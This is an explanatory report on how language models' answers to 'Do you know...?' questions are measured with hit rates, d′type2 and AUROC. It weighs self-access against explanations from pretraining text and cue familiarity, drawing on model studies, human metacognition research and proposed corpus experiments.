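# Can pretraining on questions about knowing explain a language model's apparent self-knowledge?

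## What is measured when a model is asked whether it knows something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with suitable replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. Instruction tuning is a type of fine-tuning, which is any further training of a pretrained model.

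Pretraining teaches a model many facts but gives it no list of which facts it has learned. Still, a model asked "Do you know the capital of the US?" answers yes, it answers no to some other questions of that form, and its answers predict better than chance which facts it will get right. This report calls the match between those answers and the model's accuracy apparent self-knowledge, whatever produces it. The model may be using information about its own state that its training text alone does not supply (self-access), or it may have learned from that text which questions of this kind usually get a yes (template exposure). Deciding between these explanations requires first measuring the size of the match, which is easy to get wrong.

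### Two questions in two conversations

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, adapted a test from research on human metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. They ask the model a direct question, such as "Which city does David Soul come from?", and mark its reply right or wrong. The questions come from TriviaQA, a public collection of factual questions with short answers. In a second conversation, where the model can't see the first, they ask the meta-question "Do you know the answer to the following question?", followed by the same trivia question, and the model replies yes or no.

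It matters that the model is asked whether it knows the answer separately from being asked to give it. A model that has already answered can judge that answer or simply stick to it, and either would make it unclear what a "yes" measures.

The obvious score is the share of questions on which the two replies agree, meaning the model says yes and answers correctly or says no and answers incorrectly. Park and colleagues call this raw alignment. It is misleading because a model that is right 90% of the time and always says yes scores 90%, even though its yes doesn't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that always says no can likewise score high on very hard questions.

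The remedy is to look at right and wrong answers separately:

$$\text{hit rate} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right}), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})$$

A model that always says yes has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1. One that flips a coin has 0.5 and 0.5. Only a gap between the two rates means that the answers to meta-questions discriminate. Park and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity from signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics:

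$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a normal score, the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and a share of 0.84 becomes roughly 1. ("Type 1" is the task of answering the question and "type 2" the task of judging the answer.)

The conversion to d′type2 assumes that every question produces some level of confidence in the model, that the levels for right answers and wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width, and that the model says yes whenever its confidence passes a cut-off. d′type2 is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A model more inclined to say yes has a lower cut-off, which raises the rate of yes for both right and wrong answers but doesn't change the distance. A value of zero means the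 model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as close to a ceiling.

### A worked case

OpenAI's GPT 5.2 got 85.24% of the direct questions right in their test. It said yes to 92.59% of the meta-questions, and 12.25% of those yes answers went with a wrong direct answer. These three figures fix everything else. Scaled to 10,000 questions, they give:

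| Direct question | Meta-question: yes | Meta-question: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,125 | 399 | 8,524 |
| Wrong | 1,134 | 342 | 1,476 |

The hit rate is 8,125/8,524, or 0.953, and the false alarm rate is 1,134/1,476, or 0.768. The corresponding z-scores are 1.676 and 0.734, a difference of 0.94.

GPT 5.2 said yes to more than three quarters of the questions it got wrong, and it correctly answered more than half of the questions to which it said no (399 of 741). Its raw alignment was 84.66%, slightly below the 85.24% it would have scored by always saying yes.

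The table below makes the same comparison for every unmodified model that Park and colleagues tested. The fourth column shows the agreement a model would reach by answering all meta-questions with yes or all with no, whichever gives the higher agreement. This figure depends only on the model's accuracy. The number with a B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw alignment | Best fixed answer | Yes to meta-questions | d′type2 |
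|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 92.6% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 82.2% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 53.3% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 18.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 61.7% | 50.4% | 36.2% | 0.64 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 19.1% | 0.04 |
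| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 14.6% | 0.20 |

Seven of the eight models do worse than the fixed answer, and only Qwen2.5 7B does better. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest raw alignment of the eight but the lowest d′type2 of the three proprietary models.

The five open models were tested as released, with instruction tuning but before Park and colleagues applied their training method, ESMA. ESMA rewards a model when its yes or no about whether it knows an answer matches whether it answers correctly. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores should not be taken to represent current systems.

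GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have nearly the same d′type2, but GPT 5.2 says yes more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong, compared with 95% and 77% for GPT 5.2. A user would notice this difference, but d′type2 is designed to exclude it.

A yes or no is a coarse reading of whatever lies behind it. For the three Qwen2.5 models, Park and colleagues also computed a graded confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

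$$D = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

They then ask how well D ranks right answers above wrong ones. Trying every possible cut-off and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The area equals a probability that is easier to picture:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(D_{\text{right}} > D_{\text{wrong}})$$

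with ties counting half. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random: the AUROC is the chance that the right one came with higher confidence. Chance is 0.5. The unmodified Qwen2.5 models reached 0.67 (1.5B), 0.60 (3B) and 0.68 (7B).

### Where d′type2 breaks down

Psychologists tried this kind of measure on people long ago, and it did not hold up well. In *Evaluation of a 'bias-free' measure of awareness*, Evans and Azzopardi tested a type 2 d′ that an earlier group had proposed as immune to response bias. In a visual discrimination task where participants could give as many high-confidence ratings as they liked, the measure shifted with response bias in every participant. Evans and Azzopardi's calculations had predicted this, showing that the score could be negative, zero or positive even when the ability to discriminate the stimuli was held fixed.

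The weak point is the pair of equally wide bell curves. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the assumption "highly problematic" for type 2 data, and a small invented example shows why. Let confidence for right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and confidence for wrong answers mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With the cut-off at c, the normal score of the hit rate is 1 − c and that of the false alarm rate is −c/2, so

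$$d'_{\text{type2}} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With the same confidence signal, a model scores 1.5 at a generous cut-off of −1, 0.5 at a strict cut-off of 1, and −0.5 at a cut-off of 3.

Maniscalco and Lau (2014) explain in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that the assumption fails for two-choice tasks if the stimuli themselves produce bell curves, because the curves for correct and incorrect choices then cannot be bell-shaped. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) introduced a replacement, meta-d′, which derives the right shapes from performance on the choice itself. Meta-d′ does not help here because trivia questions have an open-ended set of answers, and Park and colleagues did not use it for that reason.

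Strictly speaking, the proof against bell curves does not carry over to trivia, but the Qwen2.5 scores allow a rough check. Under the equal-width assumption, the AUROC determines d′type2 regardless of the cut-off, since AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). For the 7B model, the AUROC implies a d′type2 of 0.65, close to the 0.64 from its yes-or-no answers. The corresponding figures are 0.36 and 0.29 for the 3B model, and 0.63 and 0.20 for the 1.5B model. If the 1.5B model answers yes whenever D exceeds one half, the equal-width assumption is far off for it, and its low d′type2 is due in large part to the position of its cut-off.

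d′type2 is also sensitive to small changes in rates near 0 or 1, because normal scores change slowly in the middle of the range and fast at the ends. Raising a rate from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.05 to the score, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 0.45. At exactly 0 or 1 the score is infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compares the usual corrections, one of which adds half an observation to every cell of the two-by-two table. Strong models have rates near these extremes. In a test of 1,000 questions, Gemini 3 Flash would get about 73 wrong, and three more yes answers among those 73 would lower its d′type2 from 0.68 to about 0.43.

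AUROC does not assume normal distributions, so it is the safer measure where both are available. But sensitivity still tends to rise when the task gets easier. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data from two-choice tasks and found that none was perfect and many depended strongly on task performance. A difference in sensitivity between a model with 93% accuracy and one with 36% is therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons at similar accuracy are more reliable.

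None of these repairs shows where the discrimination comes from. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about famous subjects right and 50% of questions about obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, and says yes to every famous subject and no to every obscure one. Its hit rate is 0.615, its false alarm rate is 0.286, and its d′type2 is 0.86, close to GPT 5.2's. Yet anyone who can tell a famous name from an obscure one could have given the same answers. Both metrics combine question-side information, such as fame, topic and format, which is available to anyone who reads the question, with model-side information, which is whether this particular model stored this particular fact.

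### Calibration and refusal are different things

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse case, a person who gets only 60% of her answers right but rates each correct answer at 90% and each error at 80%. She is overconfident, but her ratings separate right from wrong perfectly.

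Park and colleagues tested the difference by applying an existing method of fine-tuning for calibration to Qwen2.5 3B. The model's expected calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 73.3% to 2.1%. Its d′type2 and AUROC improved much less, from 0.29 to 0.41 and from 0.60 to 0.64 respectively.

A model can be good at choosing when to decline because it has learned that certain kinds of question are risky, or because a search tool returned nothing. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Qwen2.5 1.5B with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to answer inside its estimated range of knowledge and decline outside it. Average precision, the method's own target, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. But d′type2 fell from 0.44 to −0.24, slightly worse than no discrimination, and accuracy on direct questions fell from 43.0%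 to 21.2%. Raw alignment rose to 78.5%, about what the model would score at that accuracy by always answering no. Sensible refusals, or percentages that are right on average, are therefore weak evidence for or against self-knowledge.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study covered models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and defined two quantities that later authors still use.

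To measure P(True), experimenters first have the model answer a question. They then show it the question with that proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". Larger models did this better, and seeing several of their own attempts before judging one also helped. But in this test the model judges a claim about the world, and it could judge an answer written by someone else in the same way.

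P(IK), for "I know", comes closer to the meta-question because the model sees the question and no proposed answer, but the model has to be trained to produce it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model to each trivia question, with some randomness in the choice of words. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model, called a value head, and fine-tuned the whole network so that this output, read at the last token of the question, predicted the label. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, but chose the value head after seeing no major gains in early experiments. P(IK) therefore reflects training on the model's own record of right and wrong answers, which an unmodified model answering a meta-question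 has not had.

This measure also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick a number at random and be right about three times in four.

P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864 for the largest model. It was also tested on other kinds of task, and the table gives the AUROC and Brier score for each. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always guessing 50% gives 0.25. The right-hand columns are for a version trained on the first four tasks. Neither version was trained on the math word problems.

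| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | Brier | AUROC, four-task training | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia generalized to every other task, strongly to arithmetic and weakly to story completion. In arithmetic, the model was excellent from the start at ranking questions it knew above those it didn't, but its probabilities were well off, another case of good discrimination with poor calibration. On story completion, the predicted probabilities were so uniformly low that always predicting 50% would have done better.

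P(IK) also responded to material in the prompt. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. A fixed table of easy and hard questions would not produce this change, but a reader who saw the article would also raise their estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly.

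Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might capture how hard a question is in general and contain little information about the model. They tested this with two models, A and B, which had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each but were pretrained on different mixtures of text. The two mostly succeeded and failed on the same trivia questions, so the researchers compared P(IK) on the 650 questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. General difficulty cannot explain why each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, but the gaps are only about six or seven points on a scale of a hundred.

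However, each model had trained on its own record of successes, and that training might explain the gap without the model drawing on its inner state. So Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes only slightly better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, and the two models predicted A's successes equally well, at 0.863.

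## How pretraining text could teach a model when to say yes

In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, the models predicted each other's successes almost as well as their own, so most of what they had learned about knowing was not specific to one model. Pretraining text could supply such information, and Park and colleagues describe one way this could happen. If the text contains exchanges such as "Q: Do you know the capital of the US? A: Yes.", a model may later respond "yes" because the terms are familiar, whether or not it can produce the answer.

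Three explanations fit this description. The model may have memorized particular pairs, so that "Do you know the capital of the US?" leads to "Yes" just as "The capital of the US is" leads to "Washington". It may instead have learned a rule from many such exchanges, such as yes for famous subjects and no for obscure ones, and could then apply that rule to questions nobody has written down. Both are template exposure, since the model learns the yes or no answers from the text. Or the model may rely on cue familiarity, saying yes because the words of the question appeared often in its training text, whether or not any text asked who knows the answer.

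The table shows what each explanation predicts for four kinds of fact. For comparison, the last column describes a model that outputs "yes" only when it can retrieve the answer. "Default" means whatever reply the model gives to a meta-question for which it has no memorized pair.

| Kind of fact | Memorized pairs | Learned rule (yes if famous) | Cue familiarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes, if the text had the pair | Yes | Yes | Yes, if stored |
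| Obscure | Default | No, even if stored | Usually no, even if stored | Yes, if stored |
| Invented, never taught | Default | No, unless the subject is famous | No for new names, yes for familiar ones | No |
| Taught after pretraining | Default | Same reply as before the teaching | More yes, even for untaught facts about the same subject | Yes for the taught facts only |

Memorized pairs are the least plausible explanation of the scores in the previous section. Few web pages can contain Park and colleagues' fixed meta-question followed by one of their trivia questions. Without a memorized pair, the model can only give its default reply, which is the same for every question and so adds nothing to d′type2.

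A learned rule doesn't have this coverage problem. The model can learn the rule even without meta-questions, because phrases like "as everyone knows" and "a little-known composer" also indicate what people tend to know.

The learned rule and cue familiarity predict nearly the same answers for the first three kinds of fact. Both give the wrong answer when the question is about an invented fact involving a familiar person. For example, a model that follows either would say yes to "Do you know in which year Mozart performed in Boston?", although Mozart never went there.

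These explanations predict different answers when developers teach a model new facts. Suppose they fine-tune it on fifty facts about an invented town. A rule about fame would still class the town as obscure, so it predicts that the model will keep saying no. Each mention makes the town's name more familiar, so cue familiarity predicts more yes answers, even to questions about the town that the fine-tuning didn't cover. Only retrieval predicts yes to questions about the taught facts and no to the others. Park and colleagues used invented facts for this reason, though whether their experiment distinguishes familiarity from retrieval depends on which questions it compares.

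### What a rule about fame can score

A model can get a high d′type2 by following a learned rule, such as always answering yes for famous subjects and no for obscure ones. This would happen if, on 1,000 questions split evenly between the two, it got 80% of the famous half and 20% of the obscure half right.

| Subject | Meta-question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes | 400 | 100 |
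| Obscure | No | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 questions the model gets right, 400 are about famous subjects, so the hit rate is 0.8. Of the 500 it gets wrong, 100 are about famous subjects, so the false alarm rate is 0.2. Therefore

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(0.8) - \Phi^{-1}(0.2) \approx 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68$$

No model in Park and colleagues' main test scored this high. Scores ranged from 0.04 for Gemma3 4B as released to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA. The rule's AUROC is 0.80, compared with about 0.75 for the Qwen2.5 models after ESMA.

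The example overstates how well the rule would score, because real questions don't divide so cleanly by fame. If the model gets 70% of the famous half and 30% of the obscure half right, the score drops to 1.05, which is still above every result in that test. With 60% and 40%, the score is 0.51, which is above those of four of the five open models as released. Scores of this size can't exclude the possibility that the models follow such a rule, though these calculations aren't evidence that they do.

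A better test is to compare hit rate and false alarm rate within each half. The rule gives a yes for every famous subject and for no obscure one, so both rates are 1 in the famous half and 0 in the obscure half. A model that retrieved its answers would still say yes more often to the questions it gets right than to those it gets wrong in each half. In practice, it is difficult to measure fame finely enough for this test, which matters because some famous subjects are more famous than others, and a rule with more than two grades of fame would discriminate within the halves too.

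Kadavath and colleagues could compare models A and B without measuring fame, since a subject's fame is the same for both models. But the two were pretrained on different mixtures of text, so a name could be common in A's mixture and rare in B's. Cue familiarity could therefore also explain why each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right.

### How familiarity misleads people

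Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in people. Someone who can't recall a name may still feel sure that she knows it, and this feeling of knowing predicts moderately well whether she will later pick the name out of a list. In 1965, J. T. Hart proposed that people have a monitoring mechanism that detects an answer in memory even when they can't bring it to mind. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes how researchers increasingly gave up this idea for the view that people infer what they know from other clues.

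Much of the evidence comes from experiments that make a question more familiar without making its answer easier to retrieve. In a 1993 study that Koriat and Levy-Sadot summarize, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim had participants learn two lists of word pairs. The first word of each pair later served as the cue for recalling its partner. When participants couldn't recall a word from the second list, they judged how likely they were to recognize it. Their judgments were higher if the cue had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the answer words across the lists made no such difference.

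An earlier experiment supported the same conclusion. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that showing people the cue beforehand raised their feeling of knowing, while showing them the answer generally did not. However, in one of the 1993 experiments, earlier exposure to the cue also led participants to produce more answers, both right and wrong, so their confidence may have come from these answers rather than from the familiar cue.

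Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tried to measure people's judgment of whether they knew an answer before they could retrieve it. Participants saw two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of them many times. For each problem, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to start answering. If they chose to compute, they had 20 seconds, but a correct retrieval earned a much larger reward.

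People who chose to retrieve the answer could usually do it. But Reder and Ritter varied how often participants saw whole problems and how often they saw their parts, and exposure to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did. The clearest cases were problems with a switched operator. Someone who had practiced 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39, whose answer she had never learned. Participants chose to retrieve on these problems just as often as on the problems they had practiced.

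Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, noticed a gap in this argument. A participant who mistakes 25 × 39 for the practiced sum 25 + 39 might begin to recall the old answer, 64, before choosing, and choose to retrieve because of it. The choice would then still depend on recalling an answer, even though that answer is wrong for the new problem.

To exclude this, they included problems that participants saw often but seldom answered. On five out of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen, so participants became more familiar with the problem without learning its answer much better. If their choice depended on an answer starting to come to mind, they should rarely have chosen to retrieve on these problems. Instead, they chose to retrieve more often when the problem was more familiar. A second experiment found the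 same result for problems that participants had become familiar with 24 hours earlier.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot's own experiment is closer to what a language model faces, because it used general-knowledge questions. They wrote the questions in sets of four. In one set, they asked who composed the ballet *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is the more familiar ballet, and composers come to mind more easily than choreographers. They used a preliminary study to choose sets in which the questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects were about equally hard.

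Forty students tried to answer 36 questions each. For every question, they estimated their chance of later picking the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25% to 100%. The estimates averaged 49.2% for familiar subjects and 33.0% for unfamiliar ones. The type of answer mattered less. Estimates averaged 44.6% where many candidates could come to mind and 37.6% where few could, and most of this difference came from the familiar subjects. The students offered an answer only 12.4% of the time, and about a quarter of those answers were right, so most of the estimates were about things they could not recall.

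Koriat and Levy-Sadot explain the pattern in two steps. First, a familiar subject prompts people to search their memory. Then whatever they recall, right or wrong, adds to their feeling of knowing. They illustrate this with an earlier study that asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody got it right, but 42% named a wrong state. Those who named no state put their chance of recognizing the right one at 45%, when it was actually 8%. Another group, asked about the less familiar College of William and Mary, gave no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know.

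These results are about people, and a language model may work differently. But they show that judgments about knowing can be fairly accurate without reading memory directly, because people usually know more about familiar subjects. They also suggest testing whether a model relies on cue familiarity by making a subject more familiar without teaching the answer, then checking whether the model says yes more often. If people infer what they know from familiarity and half-retrieved candidates, a model that did the same would not fall short of the human standard.

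### Which explanations a definition of introspection excludes

Whether an answer from cue familiarity counts as self-knowledge depends partly on definitions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use the word introspection for a language model's access to facts about itself that nobody could work out, by deduction or induction, from the training data alone. They state this as a test with two models. M1 has introspective access to a fact F if two conditions hold:

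1. M1 reports F correctly when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

The definition excludes certain sources but doesn't require any particular inner process. One of Binder and colleagues' examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If M1's training data included many corrections of its multiplication, M2 could infer the same thing from them, so the statement probably isn't introspective. It could be introspective if the data contained no such corrections.

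Memorized pairs fail this test, because M2 would find the pair in the data. A learned rule also fails, because M2 could infer it from the same examples. Cue familiarity fails to the extent that it follows from how often a name appears, because M2 could count the appearances. It could pass only where M1's familiarity with a name differs from what M2 would predict from the data.

For meta-questions, though, the definition also excludes much of what one would want to call self-knowledge. Suppose M1 does retrieve "Washington" and says yes for that reason. M2 also reports that M1 knows, because the training data names the capital of the US so often. By the second condition, M1 hasn't introspected, even though it checked its own memory. The definition works best for facts about M1 that are hard to predict from the text, such as which of two equally common facts it happened to retain. Binder and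 colleagues' experiment concerns this sort of fact. It tests whether a model predicts its own behavior in hypothetical situations better than another model trained on that behavior does.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described brainstorming, picturing a savanna and revising, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. They conclude that by far the most plausible explanation is that the model was mimicking the many human accounts of thinking and writing in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that apparent introspection can be an illusion, since models train on data that include demonstrations of introspection.

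People who answer "Do you know...?" in writing are reporting on their own memories. On the imitation view, a model answers meta-questions as those people would, so it should say yes to what people commonly know and no to what they don't, even where its own knowledge differs. Its typical error would be to say no to obscure trivia that it can answer. Llama3.2 3B fits this description, since it got 53.7% of Park and colleagues' questions right but said yes to only 14.6% of the meta-questions. But fine-tuning that encourages caution would also produce this pattern.

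Comșa and Shanahan count a model's self-report as introspection, rather than mimicry, if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. Their example is sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly estimated that its temperature was low, citing its consistent and focused responses. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced an inaccurate reply. They accept the successful case as a minimal example of introspection because the setting had affected the text the model produced, and that text had affected its estimate. Human writers have no sampling temperature, so the model could not simply have copied the report from them.

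*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues in reply that this definition misses why introspection is useful, which is that it lets a system learn about itself in a way that others can't. Its alternative definition requires the process to be more reliable than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone reading Gemini's responses could also see that they were consistent and focused, so the temperature report would fail this test unless the model judged the text better than such a reader.

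The definitions treat cue familiarity differently. Under Comșa and Shanahan's, the reply "yes, I know the answer" does not qualify if only the familiarity of the name caused it, because the stored answer played no part. "That name is familiar to me" would qualify. The definition based on effort considers how much work an outsider would need to get the same information. Most readers can tell that *Swan Lake* is famous, so a model that reports only this has no advantage over them. But an outsider would have to search a model's training data to find out which obscure names were common in it, and that takes far more work than answering a question. A model whose sense of familiarity captured those differences could have privileged access under this definition without retrieving an answer.

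### Looking for the evidence in the text

It is unclear whether pretraining text contains enough answered meta-questions to teach a model anything. No published study appears to have counted meta-questions in an open corpus, with or without their answers, or to have removed them before training a model to see what changed. Park and colleagues use an exchange about the capital of the US to illustrate the possibility, but they don't report how common such exchanges are.

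The evidence is better for fine-tuning, where developers use data that teaches models to say "I don't know". R-Tuning, for example, made a model refuse more often but brought its d′type2 below zero. Training data can therefore change how often a model claims to know something without making it better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. A change in frequency isn't enough to explain apparent self-knowledge, which requires the model to say yes to the right questions.

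Searching pretraining text for meta-questions is feasible for at least some models. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public. The text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of about 97 million educational web documents. For each of some 14,000 questions from two public datasets, they did the following:

1. A keyword search retrieved the 100 documents that best matched the question.
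2. A program checked which of these contained the correct answer as a string of characters.
3. Another language model read the passage around each match and judged whether it really answered the question.

The third step matters because an answer often turns up by coincidence. South Carolina won the previous year's NCAA women's basketball tournament, but the search for that answer found a sentence about a different team losing to South Carolina. For one dataset, 73.9% of the questions had a matching string, but only 66.2% had a supporting document after the check. To test the method, Gu and colleagues gave a model with 1.9 billion parameters the questions without supporting documents. It got 0.8% right in one dataset and 1.5% in the other.

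They then grouped the supported questions by how many documents contained the answer. Accuracy more than doubled between the rarest group (1 to 5 documents) and the most common (51 or more). A rule about fame could exploit this difference. Suppose a model is asked about equal numbers of common and rare facts, gets 40% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones right, and says yes only to the common ones. Its d′type2 would be about 0.61, close to the 0.64 of Qwen2.5 7B, the best of Park and colleagues' open models before ESMA.

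The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase. On supported questions from the first dataset, they gave an exactly matching answer at most 0.4% of the time, while the largest models, with 2.2 billion parameters, reached 25%. All the models were pretrained on the same corpus, so a rule learned from it would lead them to say yes to the same meta-questions. But the smallest models can answer so few questions that they should almost always say no. Asking both sizes the same meta-questions would show whether their answers follow the text or their own knowledge, provided the smallest models can understand a meta-question at all.

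Gu and colleagues counted documents that answer direct questions, but the same approach could find meta-questions. Researchers could search for phrases such as "do you know who" and "have you heard of", and use a language model to sort the replies into yes, no and neither. Many would probably be neither, because people often ask "Do you know who wrote this?" to get the name, and the reply is then just the name. Researchers could then check how well the replies in the corpus predict which direct questions the model gets right. If they predict nothing, the model can't have learned from them which questions it can answer. The fine-tuning data would need the same search, since the three largest nanochat models had all been fine-tuned.

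Counting names in a corpus is already practical. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) checked whether names invented by a language model were really new. They searched the Pile, a large open corpus that is the only pretraining text of the Pythia models, using infini-gram, a tool that counts how often a string occurs. For each of eight relations, such as a person's place of birth, they sampled 1,000 names, half real and half invented. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. An invented name can therefore still appear in the training text by chance, so experiments that depend on new names need this kind of check. Such counts would also let researchers compare meta-questions about equally common subjects, which they can't do by simply dividing subjects into famous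 and obscure.

The strongest test would be to pretrain a small model twice, once on the full text and once with the meta-questions removed. A third version could keep the meta-questions but swap yes and no in the replies. If the model learns its answers from these exchanges, removing them should weaken its discrimination and swapping the replies should reverse it. If neither change has an effect, neither memorized pairs nor a rule learned from meta-questions can explain its answers. But the model could still have learned a rule from phrases like "as everyone knows". It could also still rely on cue familiarity, because the names would remain in the text. Ruling out cue familiarity takes an experiment that controls both how often a name appears in the training text and which facts the model learns about it, much as Reder and Ritter controlled which sums their participants saw.

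## Experiments that teach a model invented facts

Pretraining text can't contain meta-questions about an event invented later. So if a model learns facts about such an event after pretraining and can tell which of them it knows, it isn't repeating a yes or no from that text. Park and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They taught the model invented facts, trained it with ESMA to answer meta-questions about ordinary trivia, and then asked it meta-questions about the invented facts. They needed the ESMA training because the released model barely distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, even on trivia, where its d′type2 is 0.20.

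### How ESMA trains the yes or no

ESMA is an evolution strategy, a method that improves a model by trying random changes to its parameters instead of calculating which change would help. Each round has five steps:

1. Copy the model 32 times and add a different pattern of small random noise to the parameters of each copy.
2. Ask every copy 256 trivia questions, each as a direct question and, in a separate conversation, as a meta-question.
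3. Score the copy by giving it 0, 1 or 2 points for each question.
4. Standardize the 32 scores, so that copies better than the average get a positive weight and worse ones a negative weight.
5. Average the 32 noise patterns using these weights, and add a small multiple of the result to the original parameters.

In symbols, θ stands for the parameters, ε for the noise pattern of each copy, w for the weight that the copy gets in step 4, and α for the step size:

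$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{32}\left(w_1 \epsilon_1 + w_2 \epsilon_2 + \dots + w_{32} \epsilon_{32}\right)$$

Park and colleagues move the parameters slightly toward noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it, and they repeat this 750 times.

A copy gets one point for a correct answer to the direct question and one point if its yes or no matches its success:

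| Direct question | Meta-question: yes | Meta-question: no |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model has a probability p of getting a question right. Saying yes earns 2p points on average, and saying no always earns 1 point. Yes therefore earns more on average when p is above one half, and no earns more when p is below it. A model that always says no earns 1 point per question, whatever it knows.

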